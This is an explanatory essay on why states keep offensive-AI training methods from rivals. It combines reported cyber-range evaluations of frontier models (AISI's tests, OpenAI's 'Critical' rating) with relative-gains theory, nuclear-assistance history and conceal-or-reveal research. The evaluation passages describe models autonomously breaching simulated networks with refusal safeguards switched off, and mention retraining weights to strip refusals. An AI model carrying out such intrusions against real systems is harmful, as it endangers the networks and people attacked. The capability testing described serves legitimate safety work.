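# Why States Keep Secret from Rivals How to Build Offensive AI Capabilities

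## Offensive AI capabilities and the knowledge needed to build them

An offensive AI capability is the ability of an AI system, or of people using one, to attack, disable or penetrate an opponent's systems, forces or infrastructure. A typical example is a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks and uses them to break in. A state that knows how to build such a model will very probably refuse to share the method with a rival, meaning a state whose gains in power it has reason to fear, even if it shares a good deal of other AI knowledge with that rival. Such sharing is common. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, on AI safety among other subjects. They add that a leading state might hold back because cooperation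 could improve the rival's strategic capabilities relative to its own, or expose sensitive information.

The rival in this case wants acquisition knowledge, which is the knowledge needed to build an offensive AI capability. This is different from knowing that the capability exists or having access to it. For a model that attacks networks, acquisition knowledge would include which data to train on, which practice tasks to set and how to score them, how much computing power to use, and which promising ideas failed. The state that holds this knowledge and decides whether to share it is called the disclosing state, even if it decides not to share it.

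Offensive capabilities fall roughly into cyber operations, weapons and targeting, and help with making biological or chemical weapons. Cyber operations are intrusions into an opponent's networks to spy, steal or sabotage. In weapons and targeting, AI picks out and tracks targets or steers the weapon. Armed forces mostly test such systems in private, so outsiders have little evidence about them. For biological and chemical weapons, nobody should run the full test, in which a novice tries to make a weapon with a model's help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This testing did not establish how large the danger is.

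Cyber is the best documented of these fields because testers can build a network that nobody uses, have a model attack it and measure how far it gets.

### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several such networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

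The simulation was easier than most real targets because the model started with access to the network, no defenders were at work, much of the usual defensive software was missing, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. But the newer version also solved a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was not the only company with a model at this level.

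On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model it has put at that level. The rating comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
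- The model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert judgement. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model's training data might have included some of that material, OpenAI then tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

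A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion, but it is hard to say whether the company would rate it too high or too low, because a "Critical" rating brings delay and expense but also advertises the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, was more reserved. Irregular thought that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The significance of that result depends a lot on how well protected a system must be to count as hardened.

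AISI's next test used Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the designers planted no route for the attacker to find. The models received only a goal, which comes close to OpenAI's second condition. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, after an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

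These results also need discounting. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Protective software was running, but no person or AI watched the network and responded to the intrusion. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair about the models' skill, since a bigger budget or human guidance could well improve the results, but it does not settle what would happen on a network with a good security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the same point. Help Net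 Security noted that he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Real attackers appear to be some way behind what AI has done in tests. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attackers used old weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lack, though the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile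 states. A government that learned to do in real attacks what Astra did in the simulation would have reason to keep its methods secret.

### Five things a state can disclose

The imagined state has a model that breaks into eight out of ten well-protected test networks without help. The state can let its rival have any of five things: knowledge that the model exists, knowledge of how well it performs, use of the model, its weights, or the methods for building it. Each gives the rival more than the one before.

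If the state reveals only that the model exists, the rival learns that such a model is possible. This helps the rival decide whether to fund its own attempt and gives it good reason to inspect its defences. A developer can make this kind of announcement without describing how it trained the model. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released.

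Next the state might publish the score, eight out of ten, and describe the networks. The rival would then know how worried to be and what score to aim for, but not how to reach it. People other than the builder can also measure performance once they have access to a model. In July 2026, British and US government institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes a Chinese model's success rates at building attacks on flaws that the testers gave it. Measuring those rates requires the model and a set of tasks, but not knowledge of how the model was built.

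A bolder state could run the model on its own computers and give the rival remote access. The rival could then use it to attack third parties or look for holes in its own networks, but the disclosing state could read every request, refuse some of them and end the service. Companies already restrict access in this way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit access to its strongest cyber functions. Governments can also force companies to withdraw access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from giving foreigners its two strongest models without a licence. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice and disabled both models, according to a press release from the University of Surrey. A rival with remote access can still copy some, but not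 all, of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

A state that hands over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, loses that control. The rival can run the model on its own machines, unseen by the disclosing state, and train it further, for instance to remove its refusals. The rival has eight out of ten from the first day, and the disclosing state cannot get the weights back.

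Finally, the state could share the acquisition knowledge itself by explaining how it built the model. The rival could not use this knowledge to attack immediately, because it would still have to collect the data, find the computing power and train the model.

### Why the methods are worth the most

The methods are more valuable than the weights to a rival that can afford to train large models, which is the kind of rival a leading AI state worries about most. A rival short of chips or engineers might sensibly prefer the weights because they work at once, so for that rival the weights should probably rank above the methods.

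A copied model falls behind as better ones are built, but a rival that knows the methods can build the successors itself. By December 2026, a rival with only the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a model that failed at Zero Energy every time, while one that knew how OpenAI got from Sol to Astra would have known how to build a model that succeeded in every completed run. AISI's measurements of task length give a rough idea of how quickly a copy falls behind. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate held for a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or nearly six, so a copied model that matched the best in January could manage tasks only about a sixth as long as the best could the following January.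 AISI warns that the trend is not a law, and few of its tasks are very long, but the models it tested after February were well above the trend.

A rival that knows how to build offensive models can also build them for other targets. Further training can adapt an existing model to new purposes to some extent, but a state that trains its own can choose the data and practice tasks from the start. It might want a model for attacking industrial control systems, or software that only one country's ministries use. The disclosing state's own networks are the obvious target, and the worst one for that state.

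A state that gives a rival its model's weights keeps a copy, so it can study how the model behaves, learn to recognise its attacks and prepare defences against them. The rival would also have to wonder what the giver had hidden inside the model. Bucknall and colleagues mention this sort of worry about joint research, where one side could place a backdoor (a concealed means of access) in infrastructure that both sides build. A model that the rival trains by itself has neither drawback. The disclosing state has never seen it, cannot switch it off and may not know that it exists.

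### Offensive and general knowledge

Much acquisition knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and hostile ends, so a state cannot easily set it apart and keep it secret. A model learns to program well by working out what code actually does, including where that differs from what its author intended. Finding these differences, or bugs, takes largely the same skill whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Long programming jobs also teach a model to plan, experiment and recover from mistakes, which are all skills needed to attack a network.

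The measurements fit this account. OpenAI's August announcement reported significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity in the same model. AISI compared its own doubling time of 4.7 months with the 4.2 months it calculated for software tasks, using data from the research non-profit METR, and found the two close. Similar growth rates do not prove a common cause, since more computing power could improve two unrelated skills at once. But after testing GPT-5.5, AISI warned that cyber capabilities were emerging from general gains in AI, according to the news site gentic.news.

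The overlap has limits. When Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose from 85% to 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. On tasks in evasion, which means getting past an opponent's defences unnoticed, the two models scored 52% and 51%. This is a single comparison of models from one company, and OpenAI may not have wanted to train for evasion. Still, it suggests that some offensive skills do not come from general progress alone, and that a state that wants them has to work on them specifically. Knowledge of how to do that would be the easiest part to recognise as offensive and to keep secret.

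The general knowledge is harder to withhold. Training that helps a model repair a hospital's software also helps it find flaws that an attacker could use to break in, and Bucknall and colleagues note that even safety research can raise a model's capability as a side effect. A state that keeps publishing such research therefore gives its rival part of the method. To withhold everything of possible use in an attack, it would have to stop publishing on how to train better programming models, and it would lose most of its scientific exchange with the rival.

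## Why a rival's gain counts as a loss

A state will give up scientific exchange only if it thinks that the rival's gain would hurt it more. In ordinary trade that would be an odd worry, since a seller rarely minds if the buyer does well out of the deal. The argument for treating offensive AI differently runs as follows:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them from one another.
2. A rival may use its offensive power against the disclosing state.
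3. Acquisition knowledge increases the rival's offensive power.
4. The disclosing state cannot take the knowledge back.
5. So it should share the knowledge only in return for a gain that makes up for the added danger.

Few scholars dispute that states lack a protector, a condition they call anarchy. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that, as a result, states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. A rival could promise to use an AI model only against criminals, but no court could enforce that promise.

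A rival's gain can count as a loss even if the rival is not planning an attack, because the knowledge may outlast the government that received it. A state that shares its methods therefore has to guess how the rival will behave for as long as those methods stay useful.

How much the knowledge adds to the rival's power depends on whether the rival has the chips to use it and how much of it the rival has already worked out, and the disclosing state may not know either.

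A state can cut off a rival's remote access if the rival breaks its word, but it cannot take back methods it has already explained. Before explaining them, it would therefore want the rival to deliver its side of the bargain, or want some other leverage over the rival.

The conclusion still allows a state to share its methods if it gets enough in return, but a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), offers a useful caution against counting goodwill as part of that return. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed in 1962. India got less than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed did not change who held the land. Sharing AI methods could also bring welcome goodwill, but the rival would still have its new capability.

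### Grieco's formula

The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, was arguing against liberal institutionalists, who believe that international institutions can help self-interested states to work together, largely by making cheating harder. Grieco replied that a state would worry about its partner's gains even if nobody cheated, because the partner might later use them against it. He expressed the worry in a formula:

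U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from cooperating, W is the rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. A state with a k of zero cares only about its own gain. The higher k is, the more the state cares about relative gains, meaning how its gain compares with its rival's.

Suppose that sharing a method would bring the disclosing state a gain of 5, perhaps because the rival offers some research in return, and would bring the rival a gain of 20. Then U = 5 − 15k, so sharing is worthwhile only if k is below one third. More generally, when the rival's gain W is larger than the disclosing state's gain V, sharing is worthwhile only if k < V/(W − V). Equivalently, the disclosing state should ask for enough in return to make V greater than kW/(1 + k).

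| Sensitivity k | Value of the deal when V = 5 and W = 20 | Own gain needed to break even when W = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | −10 | 10 |
| 3 | −40 | 15 |

As k rises, the break-even gain approaches 20, so a state that is very afraid of its rival will want something in return worth nearly as much as what it gives away.

Nobody has measured k, and the units are arbitrary, so the formula cannot predict what a government will do. It is more useful for identifying why people disagree. Two officials who differ over whether to share a training method may disagree about what their own side would get, how much the rival would learn, or how dangerous the rival is. Grieco thought that k was above zero even between allies, though higher between adversaries. It should be especially high for offensive AI, because a rival that learns to build an offensive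 model is most of the way to having one, whereas a rival that grows richer through trade still has to turn the money into weapons.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his own description of how states behave. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse or limit cooperation if its partner gains relatively more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should accept it. Lieshout counted this against the formula, but it could equally count against the description, since a state that turned down every deal that favored its partner would give up large benefits to avoid small gaps.

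Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that Grieco did not compare the deal with what would happen without it. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance. The same comparison matters if the rival is close to finding the method by itself. Suppose it would soon obtain 15 of the 20 units anyway. Sharing then adds only 5 to the rival's position and 5 to the disclosing state's, so there is no gap, and the deal is worth 5 however high k is. By refusing, the disclosing state would give up those 5 units and gain very little safety.

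### Many rivals, and force that states can use

Grieco's formula covers only two states. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) accepts that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argues that they matter much less when there are more states. If two states make a deal, one may fall behind the other, but both gain on the states left out.

An extension of Grieco's formula, much cruder than Snidal's own model, shows the effect. Here W is the average gain of all the states that the disclosing state worries about, and only one of them receives the method. With two such states, the average is 10, and sharing is worthwhile if k is below 1. With three, k must be below 3. With four, the average is 5, the same as the disclosing state's own gain, so sharing is worthwhile whatever k is.

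This is less reassuring for offensive AI than it looks, because the averaging treats all states as equally dangerous. If one rival accounts for nearly all the danger, the two-state case is closer to the truth. The rival could also pass the method on, and if all four states got it, the average would return to 20 and the limit on k to one third. Snidal allowed that relative gains could affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states matter most, and at present only a few can build the strongest models.

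Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shifted the question to when states would worry about relative gains. In Powell's account, states care only about how well they do themselves, but a partner's larger gain threatens them if the partner could use it to launch an attack that would gain it more than it lost. If war would leave either side worse off for starting it, the gap is harmless and the states can cooperate. On this view k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, depends on how usable force is, so it can change when weapons or defences change.

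The three scholars later debated the question in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of answering it. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on those assumptions. Grieco was less critical of Powell's model, but thought it left out other reasons states care about gaps.

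Powell's account fits offensive AI better. A state can attack a network without sending troops and can often deny doing so. AISI's tests suggest that an attack also costs little to run once the model exists, although retaliation could still do the attacker serious harm. When force is this easy to use, a rival's gain threatens even a state that doesn't care about being ahead for its own sake.

Easy attacks are not always harmful, though. A state could reasonably worry less about a rival that gets better at stealing documents than about one that learns to shut down power stations. On Powell's account, states could also become less secretive in future. If defences improved so much that attacks seldom worked, or if retaliation became swift and certain, a rival would get less use out of what it learned, and a state would have less reason to keep its knowledge secret.

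### What nuclear suppliers did

States have had to decide many times whether to help others acquire nuclear technology, which has a longer record than AI but is an imperfect comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the work. These differences would matter a great deal for inspections, but they matter less to a state deciding whom it is willing to arm.

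In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states were less likely to give sensitive nuclear assistance the more able they were to project military power over the recipient. Such assistance means helping to build a bomb, supplying weapons-grade material, or helping with plants that can produce it. A state that can threaten or invade another loses that freedom if the other gets a bomb, so it has much more to lose than a state that could never have invaded. States were more likely to help if they shared an enemy with the recipient, as when France assisted Israel while both were hostile to Egypt, or if they were less vulnerable to pressure from a superpower.

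Transfers of this kind are rare, so the statistics rest on few cases. Civilian nuclear cooperation is far more common, and Fuhrmann (2008), in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found a similar pattern there. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and made fewer agreements with states they were in military conflict with. The 2005 US nuclear agreement with India, which Fuhrmann interprets as partly a counterweight to China, fits this pattern.

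Fuhrmann also found that recipients of civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb. He argues that even help that looks harmless, such as a research reactor or training for scientists, leaves behind expertise and an organisation with an interest in using it. This supports the claim that knowledge adds to a rival's power even if it was meant for something else. The evidence is not conclusive, because governments that already wanted a bomb may have sought civilian help. Suppliers were in fact more likely to provide nuclear technology to states that were pursuing weapons.

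Both bodies of evidence support Grieco's idea that how much a state minds a gap in gains depends on its partner. Suppliers helped some states, and a common enemy could outweigh the danger of making the recipient stronger. Even adversaries received a little help, as when the United States shared some basic nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Kroenig's finding about military reach suggests that the most powerful states should be the most secretive about offensive AI, since they have the most freedom of action to lose.

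A supplier can be wrong about who its enemies will be. In the 1960s, the United States gave Iran, then a friendly state, a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it. Iran became hostile to the United States after its 1979 revolution.

The Soviet Union made a more serious version of this mistake with China. In October 1957 it agreed to help China develop nuclear weapons and promised a sample bomb with technical data. Soviet specialists worked on the Chinese programme, but relations between the two governments worsened. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing it would not deliver the sample, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its specialists. China carried on and tested its first bomb in October 1964. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border.

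When the Soviet Union ended its help, Chinese engineers kept what they had already learned. How much this mattered is hard to judge, because China had capable physicists and might have built a bomb without help, only later. The withdrawal probably delayed China, which suggests that a state should hand over knowledge in stages if it hands it over at all. The case fits Kroenig's findings only in part. The two countries had a common enemy in the United States, as Kroenig would expect, but the Soviet Union was a powerful neighbour with military reach over China, so it should have been among the more reluctant suppliers, as it became a few years later.

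### A bargain in which the leader shares

A leading state may sometimes gain more by helping its rival than by keeping everything to itself. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when this could happen in an AI race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to build weapons.

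In their model, a leader and a laggard each have a stock of basic AI knowledge. With enough of it, one of them will reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and ends the race. Neither knows how much is enough. A decisive offensive capability would be one example of such a breakthrough, although Stafford and Trager define it more broadly. In each round of the game:

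- Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. A state that does research may make a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
- Any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough. If so, the winner receives a benefit in every later round and the loser pays a cost.
- If the race is still on, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

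A leader that shares a discovery immediately loses half its value to the rival. The discovery is worth α to the leader in every round while only the leader has it, but α/2 to each side once both have it. In Grieco's terms, V is negative and W is positive, so no leader would share without some other benefit.

The laggard stops doing research, and in exchange the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, keeps it for itself, and no longer has to fear accidents in the laggard's laboratories. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a steady supply of tested knowledge without paying for the research.

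No outside authority enforces the deal. If the leader fails to share when it should, or if the laggard does any research, both permanently abandon the deal and follow their own interests, which normally means a race. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The threat stays credible because the laggard never falls further behind, so if the leader cheats, the laggard can start racing again from the same distance.

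Paying the laggard in money often works less well. The leader would pull further ahead each year until the laggard was too far behind for its threat to matter, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment works no better, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

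Stafford and Trager mention remote access to the leader's technology as another form of compensation. It seems likely to have the same weakness as money, because the leader could cut off access once the laggard had fallen too far behind to race.

### How far behind the rival must be

Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. In one example, each state has a 40% chance of a discovery in any round in which it does research, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because the laggard is unlikely to catch up, so its restraint is worth too little to the leader to justify the deal. Both accept the deal only when the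 gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

A leader that fears losing may be more willing to share than one that does not. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 and left everything else the same, no gap between the leader and the laggard produced a deal. The laggard was now willing to give up regardless of the gap, but the leader was no longer worried enough about losing to share anything.

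The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary AI progress. If it is low, a state that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without being offered anything. If it is very high, both states want to keep researching and no deal is possible. The Goldilocks effect appears at values in between.

A gap of two discoveries does not correspond to any known distance between real countries. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure the gap, but suggest that a leader could agree to share all its research up to a certain date. They also test what happens if the states cannot watch each other, an uncertainty central to other models of technology races, such as the one in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). If the laggard can do research in secret, some deals fail, but others survive, for instance when the breakthrough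 is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can instead hand over one discovery at fixed intervals.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 that it should stop the spread of weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, and American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final 1968 version promised wide exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. The concession was worth making because the objecting countries were close to having a bomb, and they accepted it because they were still far enough away.

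The promise of civilian nuclear technology may have mattered more than its delivery. Fuhrmann found that states which had legally renounced nuclear weapons were, if anything, less likely to receive the technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that civilian help may have made some recipients more likely to seek weapons, and that one historian, Dane Swango, rejects the idea that the treaty was a trade of this kind. But they cite later work by Fuhrmann which found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have them, although other factors, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, also help explain that.

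The model lets the laggard race but not attack, so it leaves out the main danger of offensive AI. Stafford and Trager list conflict and sabotage as subjects for later work. If the laggard could use each piece of shared knowledge to break into the leader's networks, the leader would lose more than α/2 by sharing, and would agree to share over a narrower range of gaps, or perhaps not at all. The leader could reduce this loss by sharing only knowledge that is of little use in an attack, which rules out most acquisition knowledge.

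A deal in which the lagging state forgoes offensive AI would need to define what that state is giving up. A state can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to weapons grade, and inspectors can tell the difference. AI has no such clear line, because programming and hacking skills overlap. A promise to forgo offensive AI might therefore require a rival to give up the most useful civilian models too, which is a lot to ask, or it might mean very little.

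It is also unclear whether a major power would agree to come second permanently. Hatz describes research by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. They concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The leader that Stafford and Trager describe openly asks its rivals to accept its dominance, and would have to offer them enough in return to compensate.

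## Showing power while hiding methods

A state that hides its methods from a rival may still want the rival to know how strong the state is. A rival that doesn't know about the state's best attack model can't be deterred by it, and may start a fight it would otherwise have avoided. But the state needs evidence to convince the rival, and that evidence may help the rival defend itself.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why this kind of ignorance is dangerous. Because war harms both sides, two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason states still fight is that each has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so rivals discount what strong states claim. A strong state may also keep quiet because its opponent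 could use the information to prepare.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If A has a 50% chance of winning, each side expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 40 and 60. Now A secretly builds a tool that raises its chance of winning to 80%. A now expects 70 from a war and will not settle for less, but B still believes the chance is 50% and will not concede more than 60. They fight, although any settlement that gave A between 70 and 90 would have left both better off.

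A could try to avoid the war by showing B the tool. The result depends on what B can do about it and on what else A has.

| What A does | A's chance of winning afterwards | What A could get in a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the tool | 80%, but B believes 50% | No settlement, and 70 on average from war |
| Shows it, and B can repair the weakness fully | 50% | 40 to 60 |
| Shows it, and B can repair very little | 75% | 65 to 85 |
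| Shows it, and has another just as good | 80% | 70 to 90 |

If B can repair the weakness fully, A does better by hiding the tool and fighting. In the last two rows, A may well do better by showing the tool.

### When states reveal secret capabilities

Those two rows correspond to the conditions that the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long put forward in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020). The paper is about clandestine capabilities, meaning military capabilities that lose much of their value once the opponent knows enough to counter them. Most weapons, such as a new tank, still work after the enemy has heard of them. But a clandestine capability depends on a weakness on the opponent's side, and it may stop working altogether if the opponent repairs that weakness.

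One example in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) is an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea knew which weaknesses the United States was using, it could remove them. But if the United States merely announced that it could disable the missiles, North Korea would have little reason to believe it.

Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think this depends on the circumstances. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability to make the opponent back down, but the opponent could then repair the weakness and raise the dispute again two years later. Revealing works best in a long peacetime competition, where a state can influence what its opponent builds and make political gains that last. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu,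 in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for revealing capabilities in crises. They argue that doing so can replace military action, reduce the risk when both sides are threatening war, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. Which view is right probably depends on whether the winner of a crisis can keep its gains.

Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability in peacetime if two conditions hold:

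- The state could replace the capability or do the same job in another way.
- The opponent would find it slow, expensive or difficult to respond.

A state will probably hide a capability if it has no substitute for it and its rival could easily counter it. If only one of these conditions holds, the outcome is harder to predict. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released radio traffic it had intercepted from Soviet air defence to show that Moscow was lying. This was an easy case for revealing because the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures. By contrast, the United States kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command, known from East German intelligence sources. The Soviet Union could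 probably have repaired the weaknesses cheaply if it had learned of them.

### Tracking Soviet submarines

Green and Long tested their theory on the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Long went through the case in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published their article.

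In the 1960s the United States became very good at finding these submarines. It believed their movements would give it early warning of a major war, and it had few other sources of warning. It also expected the Soviet Union to fix the problem fairly easily once the Soviets learned of it. Neither condition for revealing the capability held, so the United States guarded the secret closely.

It lost the secret anyway when a spy ring around John Walker, who served in the US Navy, passed it to Moscow. The Soviet Union then built much longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay close to home, protected by other Soviet forces. This was expensive and slow, but the United States also needed years to recover part of what it had lost. The spies were probably not the only cause. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) attributed the new submarines and deployments partly to changes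 in the American nuclear threat. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy act on an old preference for defence.

In the 1980s American officials began to talk much more openly about hunting Soviet missile submarines, including in testimony to Congress. In January 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that included sending its own submarines under the Arctic ice to sink them, according to CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*. Long attributes this openness to American confidence that Soviet industry could not easily build quiet submarines, even if the Soviets knew why they needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

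The change fits the second condition well, though American confidence was partly misplaced. According to CIMSEC, the Soviet Akula class, introduced in the mid-1980s, was nearly as quiet as American submarines. Owen Cote's history *The Third Battle* (2003) also dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to those years. The Akulas were attack submarines without the long-range nuclear missiles at issue, so the United States may still have been right about the missile submarines it most wanted to find. Green and Long's theory is about what a state expects, so a wrong forecast does not refute it, but a government that used the theory to decide what to reveal would need its forecast to be correct.

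Threatening the missile submarines was also risky. CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming* describes the argument that Soviet leaders might fire their missiles rather than lose them. A state that hinted its AI could disable a rival's nuclear command would give the rival the same reason to launch first.

Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, objected that revealing a capability can help the technology spread. An opponent that learns what is possible may copy the capability as well as defend against it, and so may other countries. For submarine hunting this danger was modest because few navies could have afforded to copy the Americans. It is greater for AI because many more countries and companies can train models than can run a fleet of nuclear submarines. A defender of Green and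 Long's theory could answer that the spread depends on how much the state reveals about the technology. Holmes distinguishes between what a force can do and the equipment it uses to do it. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away and still keep the technical data on its missiles and sensors secret.

### Selective disclosure

The United States did something like this with stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to see on radar. In the 1980s it let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding it false information about how it worked. Green and Long's account relies partly on one of the deception's designers, who had some reason to exaggerate its success. But a 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, although Soviet officials knew it was coming and could take it into account.

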